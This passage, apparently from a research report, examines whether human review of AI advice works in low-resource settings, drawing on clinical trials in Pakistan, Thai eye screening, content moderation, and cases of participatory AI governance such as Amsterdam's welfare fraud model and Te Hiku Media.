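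Abaluck and colleagues had told the health workers that the advice could be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. This general warning did little to make them selective. However, the health workers' plans had no effect on anyone's treatment, and someone responsible for a real patient might have examined each suggestion more carefully.

### Three trials with doctors in Pakistan

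A team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) studied the two failures separately by having doctors work through written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's answers.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, later published in *Nature Health*, randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4o, while the others had only conventional resources. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six cases, and graders scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

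This is a very large gain, but it cannot show how much the training contributed, because both groups had received it. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so on average these doctors made its answers worse, by ignoring good advice, using the model poorly or both. According to LUMS, doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or context that the model seems to have missed. A reviewer who could recognise those cases would improve on the model, but these doctors evidently could not do so reliably.

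That result counts against the claim that human review improves decisions, at least for written cases. It is weaker evidence about clinics. In a written case, much of the work of examining the patient and deciding what to write down is already done, but in a clinic somebody has to do it before a model can offer any advice.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. It gave 44 doctors six cases and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment,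 the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

The researchers attribute this loss to automation bias, which probably explains some of it. But even a doctor who spotted and rejected every planted error would have had no good advice on those three cases, while the other group had good advice on all six. If the 14-point loss came entirely from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case, almost the same as the 27.5 points that doctors in the first trial lost by not having a model. The two trials had different participants and their scores are not strictly comparable, so this does not prove that the flawed advice was harmless. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled.

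The trial compared flawed advice with perfect advice, but a health service deciding whether to adopt AI in clinics without specialists has to compare imperfect advice with no advice.

### A second opinion from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to help doctors tell good advice from bad. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence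 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is some of the best evidence so far that a warning can improve human review. General warnings had little effect in Nigeria or in the European hiring experiment, perhaps because they did not tell people which advice to doubt. A rating for each case does tell them, and in principle it can encourage doctors to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice. It can also be used where there is no second doctor.

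However, the planted errors may have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted these errors into one model's answers, so there was no particular reason for the other three to make the same ones. Models that learned from similar data may make the same real mistakes, for example about a disease that is common in rural Pakistan but rare in the medical literature. They would then give a green light to the advice that most needed checking. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is not clear how much each contributed.

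### What the trials leave untested

None of these trials measured whether AI narrowed a disparity between social groups. The Kenyan trial compared results by age, type of condition, time of day and day of the week, but not by income or ethnicity. Average results could improve while the gap between groups widens. For instance, an alert that recommends a test patients must pay for will help those who can afford the test more than those who can't. The Pakistani trials used written cases, so they had no patients to compare.

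The evidence from working clinics also comes mainly from private urban ones. Penda's staff have regular training, audits, laboratories and electronic records, which most Kenyan clinics lack. The trial report suggests that AI Consult might help more in clinics where the standard of care is lower, because there is more to improve. But the study of the first version argues that Penda's laboratories, supplies and training allowed clinicians to act on its advice. A rural clinic without a laboratory could therefore have the most errors to correct but be the least able to act on the advice.

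Research in public facilities is at an earlier stage. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues tested a tool for newborn care in two public facilities in Kenya, but not in a randomised trial (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 2026).

It is also unclear whether scarcity itself makes people worse at judging AI advice, because no trial here compared rich and poor settings, or busy clinicians with less busy ones. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, or 10 to 12 minutes for each. The Pakistani doctors had about as long per case and no patients waiting, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Experiments in Germany, Italy and the United States show that people in rich countries adopt biased recommendations too. These failures can therefore happen without scarcity, though scarcity could make them more common. Researchers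 could test this by giving all clinicians the same AI, randomly assigning some of them more time per patient or a senior doctor to call, and comparing how much safe and unsafe advice each group accepts.

All the trials took place where a trained person was available to receive the advice, so they do not show how a rule requiring human review would affect a community with no clinician.

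## Interviews and fieldwork in low-resource settings

Researchers can use clinical trials to measure how often health workers accept bad advice, but interviews and fieldwork are better suited to finding out why a reviewer who notices a mistake lets it stand, or why there is no reviewer at all. Findings from interviews and fieldwork suggest that review depends on having a qualified person who understands the case and its language, has time to examine it, is free to override the system, and has somewhere to refer the person affected. Reviewers also need to hear what happened afterwards so they can learn from it.

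A review can fail if even one condition is missing, so small shortfalls compound. Suppose each of the first five conditions holds in 90% of cases for one group and 80% for another, independently of the rest. All five then hold in 59% of the first group's cases (0.9⁵) but only 33% of the second's (0.8⁵), so a gap of 10 percentage points in each condition becomes a gap of 26 points overall. In practice, shortages tend to occur together, since a clinic without a specialist is probably short of time as well. This makes the combined loss smaller than the calculation suggests, but it also means that fixing a single condition helps less.

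Interviews with about twenty people can establish that a condition is sometimes missing and show how its absence leads to a mistake, but not how often this happens. Direct observation is valuable because people may describe their own work inaccurately. Research confined to poorer countries cannot show whether reviewers in rich countries face the same problems.

### Finding someone qualified

For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who research or build AI for health care in 13 countries, including Ghana, Lebanon, Colombia and Indonesia. The interviewees considered human oversight essential but said that few people around them had the training to provide it. Many developers and regulators had never studied AI ethics or governance, so they relied on foreign experts to write guidelines and assess risks. These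 experts brought knowledge, but their frameworks often reflected Western priorities and did not always suit local health services.

Ethics committees, which decide whether research on people may go ahead, had similar difficulties. Interviewees found it hard to explain their models to committee members and thought that some committees made up for their lack of technical knowledge by being too cautious. Some tools faced needless delays, while others escaped scrutiny. One interviewee said that companies in Mexico, which has no law on AI, could seek approval abroad to gain credibility at home or go ahead without approval, because no authority could stop them. Another offered to train regulators and needed six or seven months to get one agency to discuss it, partly because the regulators did not know which of them was responsible for AI. Oversight mostly consisted of teams dealing with problems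 as they came up.

These are the views of people who make the tools. Baka and colleagues focused their recruitment on grantees of Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also funded the study. They interviewed one to three people in each country, and no patients, nurses or regulators. A developer waiting for approval has a reason to think a committee is too cautious. The interviewees' belief that people must check AI doesn't show that such checks work. Their admissions about their own lack of training are more convincing, because they had little to gain by making them.

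Thai eye clinics lacked a different kind of expertise. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early detection can help prevent. Nurses in these clinics photographed patients' retinas, but *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that most could recognise damage without knowing how severe it was. An eye specialist, usually working elsewhere, decided who needed an examination. Nurses saved normal-looking photos for several weeks before emailing them together, and the answers typically took another one to two weeks.

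Google developed an AI system that could assess a photo on the spot. Beede, a researcher at the company, describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) how the team regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them. A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the system about as accurate as retina specialists. The system was correct in 79.2% of its positive results and 95.5% of its negative results, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for the specialists. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded that study.

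These figures are a reason not to make a specialist confirm every result. That would bring back much of the wait, and specialists working alone made no fewer mistakes than the system. Specialists who saw both the photo and the system's assessment might do better than either alone, but in a country short of specialists their time is probably more useful for the photos the system cannot assess.

### Understanding the language

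Content moderators decide which posts may stay on a social media platform. Companies often send them cases they cannot judge, even when they speak the language. Wrongly removing a post silences someone, and wrongly keeping one can expose a person or a whole ethnic group to abuse.

Platforms use both software and people to moderate content. Automated filters search for banned words, match images against known ones, or use models trained to recognise abuse. Human moderators, mostly hired through outsourcing companies, review individual posts. Increasingly, they also label the examples used to train the filters, so a moderator who misreads a dialect can pass the mistake on to the software.

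In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Each language has between 10 million and 100 million speakers but little of the data that AI models need. The researchers interviewed moderators, company staff, users and others, and surveyed 562 frequent users of social media.

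Employers often treated each language as uniform. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, in a less familiar dialect. Outsourcing companies in Kenya hired mostly Kenyans, partly to avoid arranging visas, and had them moderate posts from Tanzania. A few Quechua speakers had to cover varieties that differ greatly and have few fixed spelling rules. In the Tamil study, moderators received posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. Applicants for Kiswahili work had to pass an English test, because the job included posts from Britain and North America and the rules were in English.

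*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) describes related weaknesses in the software, based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. Filters commonly reduce words to their roots before analysing them. In Tamil, this can turn a word for a body part, often used in sexual harassment, into the root for "sprout", so the abuse goes undetected. Software that identifies languages also confuses Arabic with Farsi and Urdu, which have similar scripts, and struggles with posts that mix Tamil and English.

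Companies use language identification to send posts to moderators with the right skills. When it fails, the posts that the filter is least able to classify may go to moderators who lack the skills to judge them.

Reviewers who speak a language may still miss abuse in it. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that the data labellers whom companies hire, usually men, would rate a comment such as "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. Survivors of harassment who helped with the researcher's project recognised such comments as part of the abuse that Indian women face online. The same team identified "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burkas. Having been a target of abuse is a useful qualification for reviewing such comments, but few employers recruit for it.

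The two studies agree closely, but they share a researcher and cover the same four languages, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither measured how many more mistakes moderators make with an unfamiliar dialect. A platform could measure this by sending the same posts to moderators from different countries and comparing their decisions, but companies keep most of their moderation work secret.

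### Having time

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 posts a day or risk losing income. In an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break, this leaves 25 to 36 seconds per post, about as long as online participants spent on each defendant in Green and Chen's experiment. Anyone who stops to look up an unfamiliar expression falls behind. In some offices, moderators who needed to recover from disturbing material had to use part of the same one-hour break, and they got no more time off once they had used it up.

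The moderators also started with little preparation. Many had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "data annotation" and learned what the job was only in training. The training usually lasted two weeks and used Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities. Moderators who talk to researchers despite confidentiality agreements may be unhappier than their colleagues, so these accounts may not be typical. But several moderators described the quotas, which are company policy and don't depend on how moderators feel about the job.

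In Thailand, the AI took up some of the time it was meant to save. The system had learned from high-quality images, but nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the photos. Nurses then tried to retake or edit them. The system also had to upload each photo, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

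### Being free to disagree

A moderator can keep or remove a post but has little influence over the rules. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based abuse because their American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They had to leave up some posts they recognised as harmful because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no rule.

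Adapting moderation rules to each place does not necessarily help the people with the least power. TikTok, which adapts some of its policies, would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. One moderator had to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Elswah and colleagues warn that rules based on local norms can suppress posts about women's rights and posts by gay and transgender people. Moderators also found the rules hard to apply and often forgot which version belonged to which region.

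The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums has moderators handle posts from their own country and relies less on automation. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. But it has only about three million users, and a global platform would need far more moderators to copy this approach.

Oversight depends on staff rank as well as on rules. Several Thai nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings of retinal photos, and they hoped the AI's results would support them. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. The AI may give a nurse more influence when its result matches the nurse's reading, but a doctor who already distrusted the nurse's judgement is unlikely to choose it over a conflicting result from the AI. A hospital that wants nurses to catch the system's errors would therefore have to tell doctors to take nurses' objections seriously.

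Some people may not think to object. In interviews for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), respondents described high trust in automation and great hopes that AI would modernise public services. AI seemed neutral, and therefore authoritative, because no human appeared to be involved. Outsiders often could not see what data went into a system, how it worked or what it decided, so they had little evidence with which to question it.

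Other researchers surveyed 459 people in India and found that 79.2% were willing to accept AI decisions. In 32 interviews, they also found that some people forgave a system's mistakes or blamed themselves for them. Someone who takes the blame for a system's error has no reason to appeal, so a review that starts only on request is much less useful. Neither piece of research involved observing officials at work, and willingness to accept AI in a survey is weak evidence of how a caseworker handles a doubtful file. That willingness may still partly explain why officials in Telangana so often sided with the software.

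### Having somewhere to refer people

When the Thai system rejected a photo, the study's original rules required the patient to see an eye specialist. Many patients had to travel to another clinic on another day, which was hard without a car or paid time off. This frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the photo. If 20 of every 100 patients had unusable photos and two of those 20 had the disease, the other 18 would make the trip unnecessarily.

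Rejecting poor photos is a form of selective abstention, like leaving doubtful loan applications to staff, and in both cases a rule that applies to everyone burdens some people more than others. Lighting varied between clinics, so a patient at a badly lit clinic was more likely to have to make the journey than one with equally healthy eyes at a better-lit clinic. The journey also costs a poor patient a larger share of their income, and those who can't afford it may go without an examination.

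Beede reports that the team changed the rule after seeing its effects. Eye specialists then reviewed each rejected photo alongside the patient's medical records and referred only patients who seemed to need it. This is some of the clearest fieldwork evidence for human review, because a remote specialist could use information the system lacked without the patient having to travel. Beede says the change reduced unnecessary trips, missed work and anxiety, but does not say by how much.

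Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the developers could have prevented these problems by learning from nurses and patients before using the system in clinics. A nurse may well have mentioned the lighting and the internet connection. But Okolo also notes that the researchers did fieldwork before introducing the system, and it still ran into serious trouble. Asking people how they work may not reveal what will go wrong with a tool they have never used, so a short trial in a few ordinary clinics might have been more informative than further interviews.

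Elswah and colleagues say that campaigning by civil society groups is often the only way for social media users to get a moderation decision explained or corrected. This favours people with connections to such groups, and a Quechua speaker in a mountain village is less likely to have them than a journalist in Lima. Some users get around moderation by misspelling words or replacing them with emojis, and some Quechua speakers post in Quechua rather than Spanish because platforms often leave it unmoderated. The lack of moderation protects their posts from wrongful removal, but it also protects abusive posts in Quechua.

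### Hearing what happened next

Nurses hoped that instant results from the Thai system would help them get better at reading photos. But instant results only show whether the AI agrees with them. To learn whether the AI was right, they need a specialist's findings from examining the patient, which may be weeks later and in another clinic. Without this information, nurses will go on believing they are right, whether they usually defer to the system or overrule it. Recruiters and bankers in the European hiring experiment complained of the same lack of feedback.

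Moderators seldom have a way to report the problems they notice. Some online forums let them tell policy staff when a rule did not make sense in Tamil, but moderators on the large platforms had little power to change a policy even when they were the company's only experts in the language. Outside researchers could identify some of these problems, but companies have restricted their access to posts. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that people used a word meaning "spots" to spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis, and words from a popular song during the 2022 election. A filter or training course based on the older vocabulary would miss the newer abuse, and the specialist had no access to the posts needed to track the change.

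Baka and colleagues' interviewees described a similar gap in health care, where meeting ethical requirements often meant completing a checklist rather than monitoring a tool in use. When the Thai research came out in 2020, American and European approval rules for medical AI focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. The Thai team discovered the problem with rejected photos because its members were in the clinics, where researchers are not usually present once a system is in routine use.

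The Thai system has since moved beyond research. Google (2025) announced a partnership with the company Perceptra to screen a million disadvantaged people in Thailand. To assess whether the programme narrows the gap in preventable blindness, clinics would need not only accuracy figures but also records of how many photos the system rejects and how many referred patients see a specialist, compared between poorer and richer districts.

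## Cases where affected people took part in governing AI

The Thai nurses and the content moderators could often see what was wrong with a system but had no power to change it. In the four cases below, affected people or their representatives had a formal role in governing AI, though some had far more power than others.

| Case | Who took part | What they could decide | What changed | Was a disparity measured afterwards? |
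|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | A council of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others | Nothing; they gave advice | The city dropped some variables but carried on for 20 months after the council told it to stop | Yes, but not the effect of the council's changes |
| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | A Māori broadcaster, including its language specialists | Whether to release a model, and on what terms | Specialists held back a model that misspelled a regional pronunciation | No |
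| Standard on accessible AI, Canada | A 17-member committee, under rules reserving at least 30% of places for disabled people | The text of a voluntary standard | Organisations that adopt it must involve disabled people | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI, United States | 1,002 adults recruited through a survey company | Which principles guided an experimental model | Researchers trained a model on those principles | Yes, on a test of stereotyping |

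### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, describes the city as determined not to repeat the national childcare benefits scandal. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

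The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the city's public description of the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision. Smart Check therefore had several human reviewers as well as public consultation.

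The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, opposed the project, although the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte were among those who approved it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. Two more meetings failed to persuade its members, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process every applicant's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

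The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. Elected city councillors learned about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2022) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make a project look legitimate but keeps the important decisions for itself. Smart Check partly fits this description. The Participation Council influenced which variables the model used, but not whether the city should score applicants at all, which mattered more to its members. The project page still credits citizen participation with a "crucial role". However, the city gave journalists its model and test results, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to look legitimate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the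 project, because its members feared another scandal.

### What Amsterdam's bias tests found

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. The table shows how much these results depend on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
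| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the gap was 4 percentage points, and non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a wrongful flag. The gap was 18 points by the third measure, the chance that the model will flag someone who has done nothing wrong, which an honest applicant might well care about most. By the fourth, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. Choosing among these measures is a choice about values, and benefit recipients could have advised on it without technical training.

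The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. To correct the model, the city changed how much weight different past cases had in its training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

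In the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose and the chance of finding a problem barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. According to the city's project page, however, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, though the bias test was inconclusive.

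The journalists describe the model's performance in more detail, but they rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only about 18 people, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The city could then neither show that the model discriminated against women nor rule it out.

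In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also recommended ending it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping the model did not make the screening fair, because the work went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The case also doesn't show whether the council's advice narrowed a disparity, because the city removed variables in response but published no comparison of the model with and without them.

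City councillors abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Their decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the council was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Amsterdam has since set up a new council on welfare that, like the old one, can only advise. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) requires that benefit recipients or representatives of their organisations fill at least six of its maximum of twelve seats.

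### Te Hiku Media and control over Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, builds its own AI, so it did not have to persuade another organisation to listen. It has recorded the Māori language, te reo Māori, since 1990. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station develops software that turns Māori speech into text. Nine of the eleven people on its data science project are Indigenous, and the station is accountable to five local tribes.

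Its approach closely matches the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control.** They have the right to govern data about their people, lands and culture.
- **Responsibility.** Anyone who uses the data should be able to show how it supports Indigenous self-determination.
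- **Ethics.** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

CARE complements an earlier set of principles, FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not address who gains from the sharing, so a company could follow it and still charge speakers of a language for products built from their own language data.

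Te Hiku puts these ideas into practice through its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship. Most open-source licences allow anyone to use the software for almost any purpose. By contrast, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) explains that Te Hiku's licence is meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the community that supplied the data. According to Kukutai (2024), the version that covers Te Hiku's programming interface bans surveillance and tracking and does not let users build their own collections of Māori language data. ITU reports that the licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations. But it binds only those who accept it, so it cannot stop a company from training a model on Māori recordings found elsewhere online.

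The station's staff also decide when a model is ready. Before each release, engineers check the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, and two or three language and data specialists read the transcripts. One new version had a lower error rate than the last, but the specialists noticed that it sometimes split words into nonsense when speakers pronounced "wh" as "h", as many native speakers in the region do. "Whakarongo" (to listen), for example, sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The specialists held the new version back until the engineers had added about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. This fixed the fault and lowered the overall error rate further.

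An average error rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose 10% of recordings come from speakers with the regional pronunciation, and the software gets 12% of words wrong for all speakers. A new version lowers the error rate to 9% for the other speakers but raises it to 20% for the regional group. The average falls to 10.1%, so the new version looks better even though it has opened a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups. In Te Hiku's case, people who knew the dialect noticed the problem and had the authority to stop the release. Of the four cases, this one gives the best evidence that participation can prevent a disparity, but Leoni and colleagues do not report separate error rates for the regional speakers, so the size of the gap is unknown.

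Over several versions, Te Hiku's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The station adopted a newer type of model and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, so community control was not the only reason for the improvement. But community control may have made the recordings easier to collect. The station first explained its aims to elders and recorded their voices. It then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

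Sloane and colleagues argue that contributing data is work, and that AI developers often fail to acknowledge it or pay for it. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, distinguish inclusion from participation: a person whose voice is in a dataset is included, but participates only if they can influence what happens to it. Te Hiku responds to both concerns through the licence, by promising contributors a shared benefit and keeping control within the community. That seems fair when people give an hour to help save their language, but it would seem less fair if they spent months labelling data.

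Community control requires someone to decide who the community is. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but many others speak te reo Māori. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a Māori voice model that its developer, Keegan, chose not to release publicly. He is instead discussing guardianship with three tribes. A community that owns its data can still depend on others for the money to use it. A New Zealand company donated a year of hosting and computing power for Keegan's model, so the tribes may soon have to find a way to pay for it. Te Hiku's programme to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools has seven years of government funding, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

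### Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI

Canada sets general rules for involving disabled people in AI. In December 2025 the government body Accessibility Standards Canada published the standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, developed by a committee of 17 academics, civil servants, staff of disability organisations, employees of companies such as Adobe, and others. The agency selected the members under rules that reserve at least 30% of places for disabled people with lived experience and 30% for other disadvantaged groups. It also pays disabled people to encourage them to take part. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard* page, the centre wrote the first draft and its director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the committee. OCAD University reports that the public and international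 disability organisations also contributed.

One reason the standard gives for involving disabled people is that better data cannot fully solve what it calls statistical discrimination. For example, software that supervises an online exam might treat unusual eye movements as a sign of cheating. Even if its training data includes blind students in proportion to their share of all students, say one in a thousand, their eye movements will still look unusual. Disabled people also differ greatly from one another, so a model may have few similar cases to learn from. The standard therefore requires organisations to obtain informed consent and offer an equivalent alternative before subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions.

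In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Organisations that adopt it must, among other things:

- seek disabled people's views at every stage, from planning a system to monitoring it
- have disabled people or their organisations test a system before use, and pay them fairly
- set limits on acceptable risk together with national disability organisations
- report accuracy separately for disabled people and keep a public register of harms
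- stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, until they fix the problem
- offer a decision by a person with expertise in disabled people's needs, or one that such a person supervises

The standard goes much further than the legal duties to consult in Europe and the United States. Testing before use can catch faults that an organisation's own staff would miss, and payment addresses the objection about unpaid work. If disability organisations help set the limits on risk, they also influence when a system must stop. Requiring expert reviewers would make it less likely that review is only a formality, although an organisation may struggle to find them.

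However, the organisation itself decides whether a system has crossed a limit, and it can listen to disabled people's views and then reject them. The standard requires that disabled people take part in governance and decision-making, but only recommends recruiting them as staff or board members. It is also voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it. The agency can recommend its standards to the responsible minister, who could make this one binding on federally regulated organisations.

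The standard contains no evidence that following it would reduce a disparity. It requires organisations to report accuracy separately for disabled people, so researchers could test its effect by comparing organisations that adopt it with similar ones that do not.

### Public input to a language model

A chatbot that millions of people use could affect almost anyone. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of the American public to help write a chatbot's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) builds on an existing method in which a language model learns to prefer answers that fit a constitution, a written list of principles that Anthropic normally wrote itself.

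The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilots without this filter produced poor data. According to the paper's appendix, participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family recently. This requirement probably left out many people who will be affected by AI but do not follow it, so the sample was less representative than its demographics suggest.

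Participants proposed rules such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers had started the list with 21 statements of their own. They removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275 statements, and software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

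score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included. One that 98% of group A but 65% of group B supports scores 0.64 and is excluded, even though overall support would be about the same with the experiment's group sizes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller opinion group, but not a minority whose members are spread across both groups. Suppose 5% of each group are disabled and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily becomes a rule. To detect such cases, the researchers would have had to compare votes across demographic groups, which they chose not to do for privacy and ethical reasons.

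They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics. On a test of social bias, the public's model scored better in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. One question, for example, is which of two people had trouble with a phone, when the only information given is that one is old and the other young. A model that picks the old person is relying on a stereotype.

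This is a rare case in which researchers measured bias after a participatory process and had a close comparison. But the score may have improved because the public's constitution stressed objectivity, which could make a model more likely to answer that it cannot tell. The model trained on that constitution did decline more often to give opinions on political questions. A company could have written the same principle without consulting the public. The experiment therefore shows that this constitution produced a less biased model on one test, but not that public participation was needed or that the model would narrow real gaps in hiring or health care.

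Participants also had limited control. Anthropic and its partner chose the method, the starting statements and the cutoff, and the company decided what to do with the result. At least one idea did reach a product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added a principle from this research that encourages respect for disability rights.

Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) takes up this question, noting that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow a specific principle. People who win a vote on a rule gain little if the model doesn't follow it. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which may make principles more precise but gives experts more influence over how to interpret those wishes.

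### Community organisations as partners

A survey participant spends perhaps half an hour on a project, but an organisation can stay involved for much longer. Sloane and colleagues favour lasting relationships over one-off consultations. Te Hiku's specialists could recognise a fault in a new model because they had worked with the earlier ones. In the welfare cases, organisations brought legal challenges that few individuals could have afforded.

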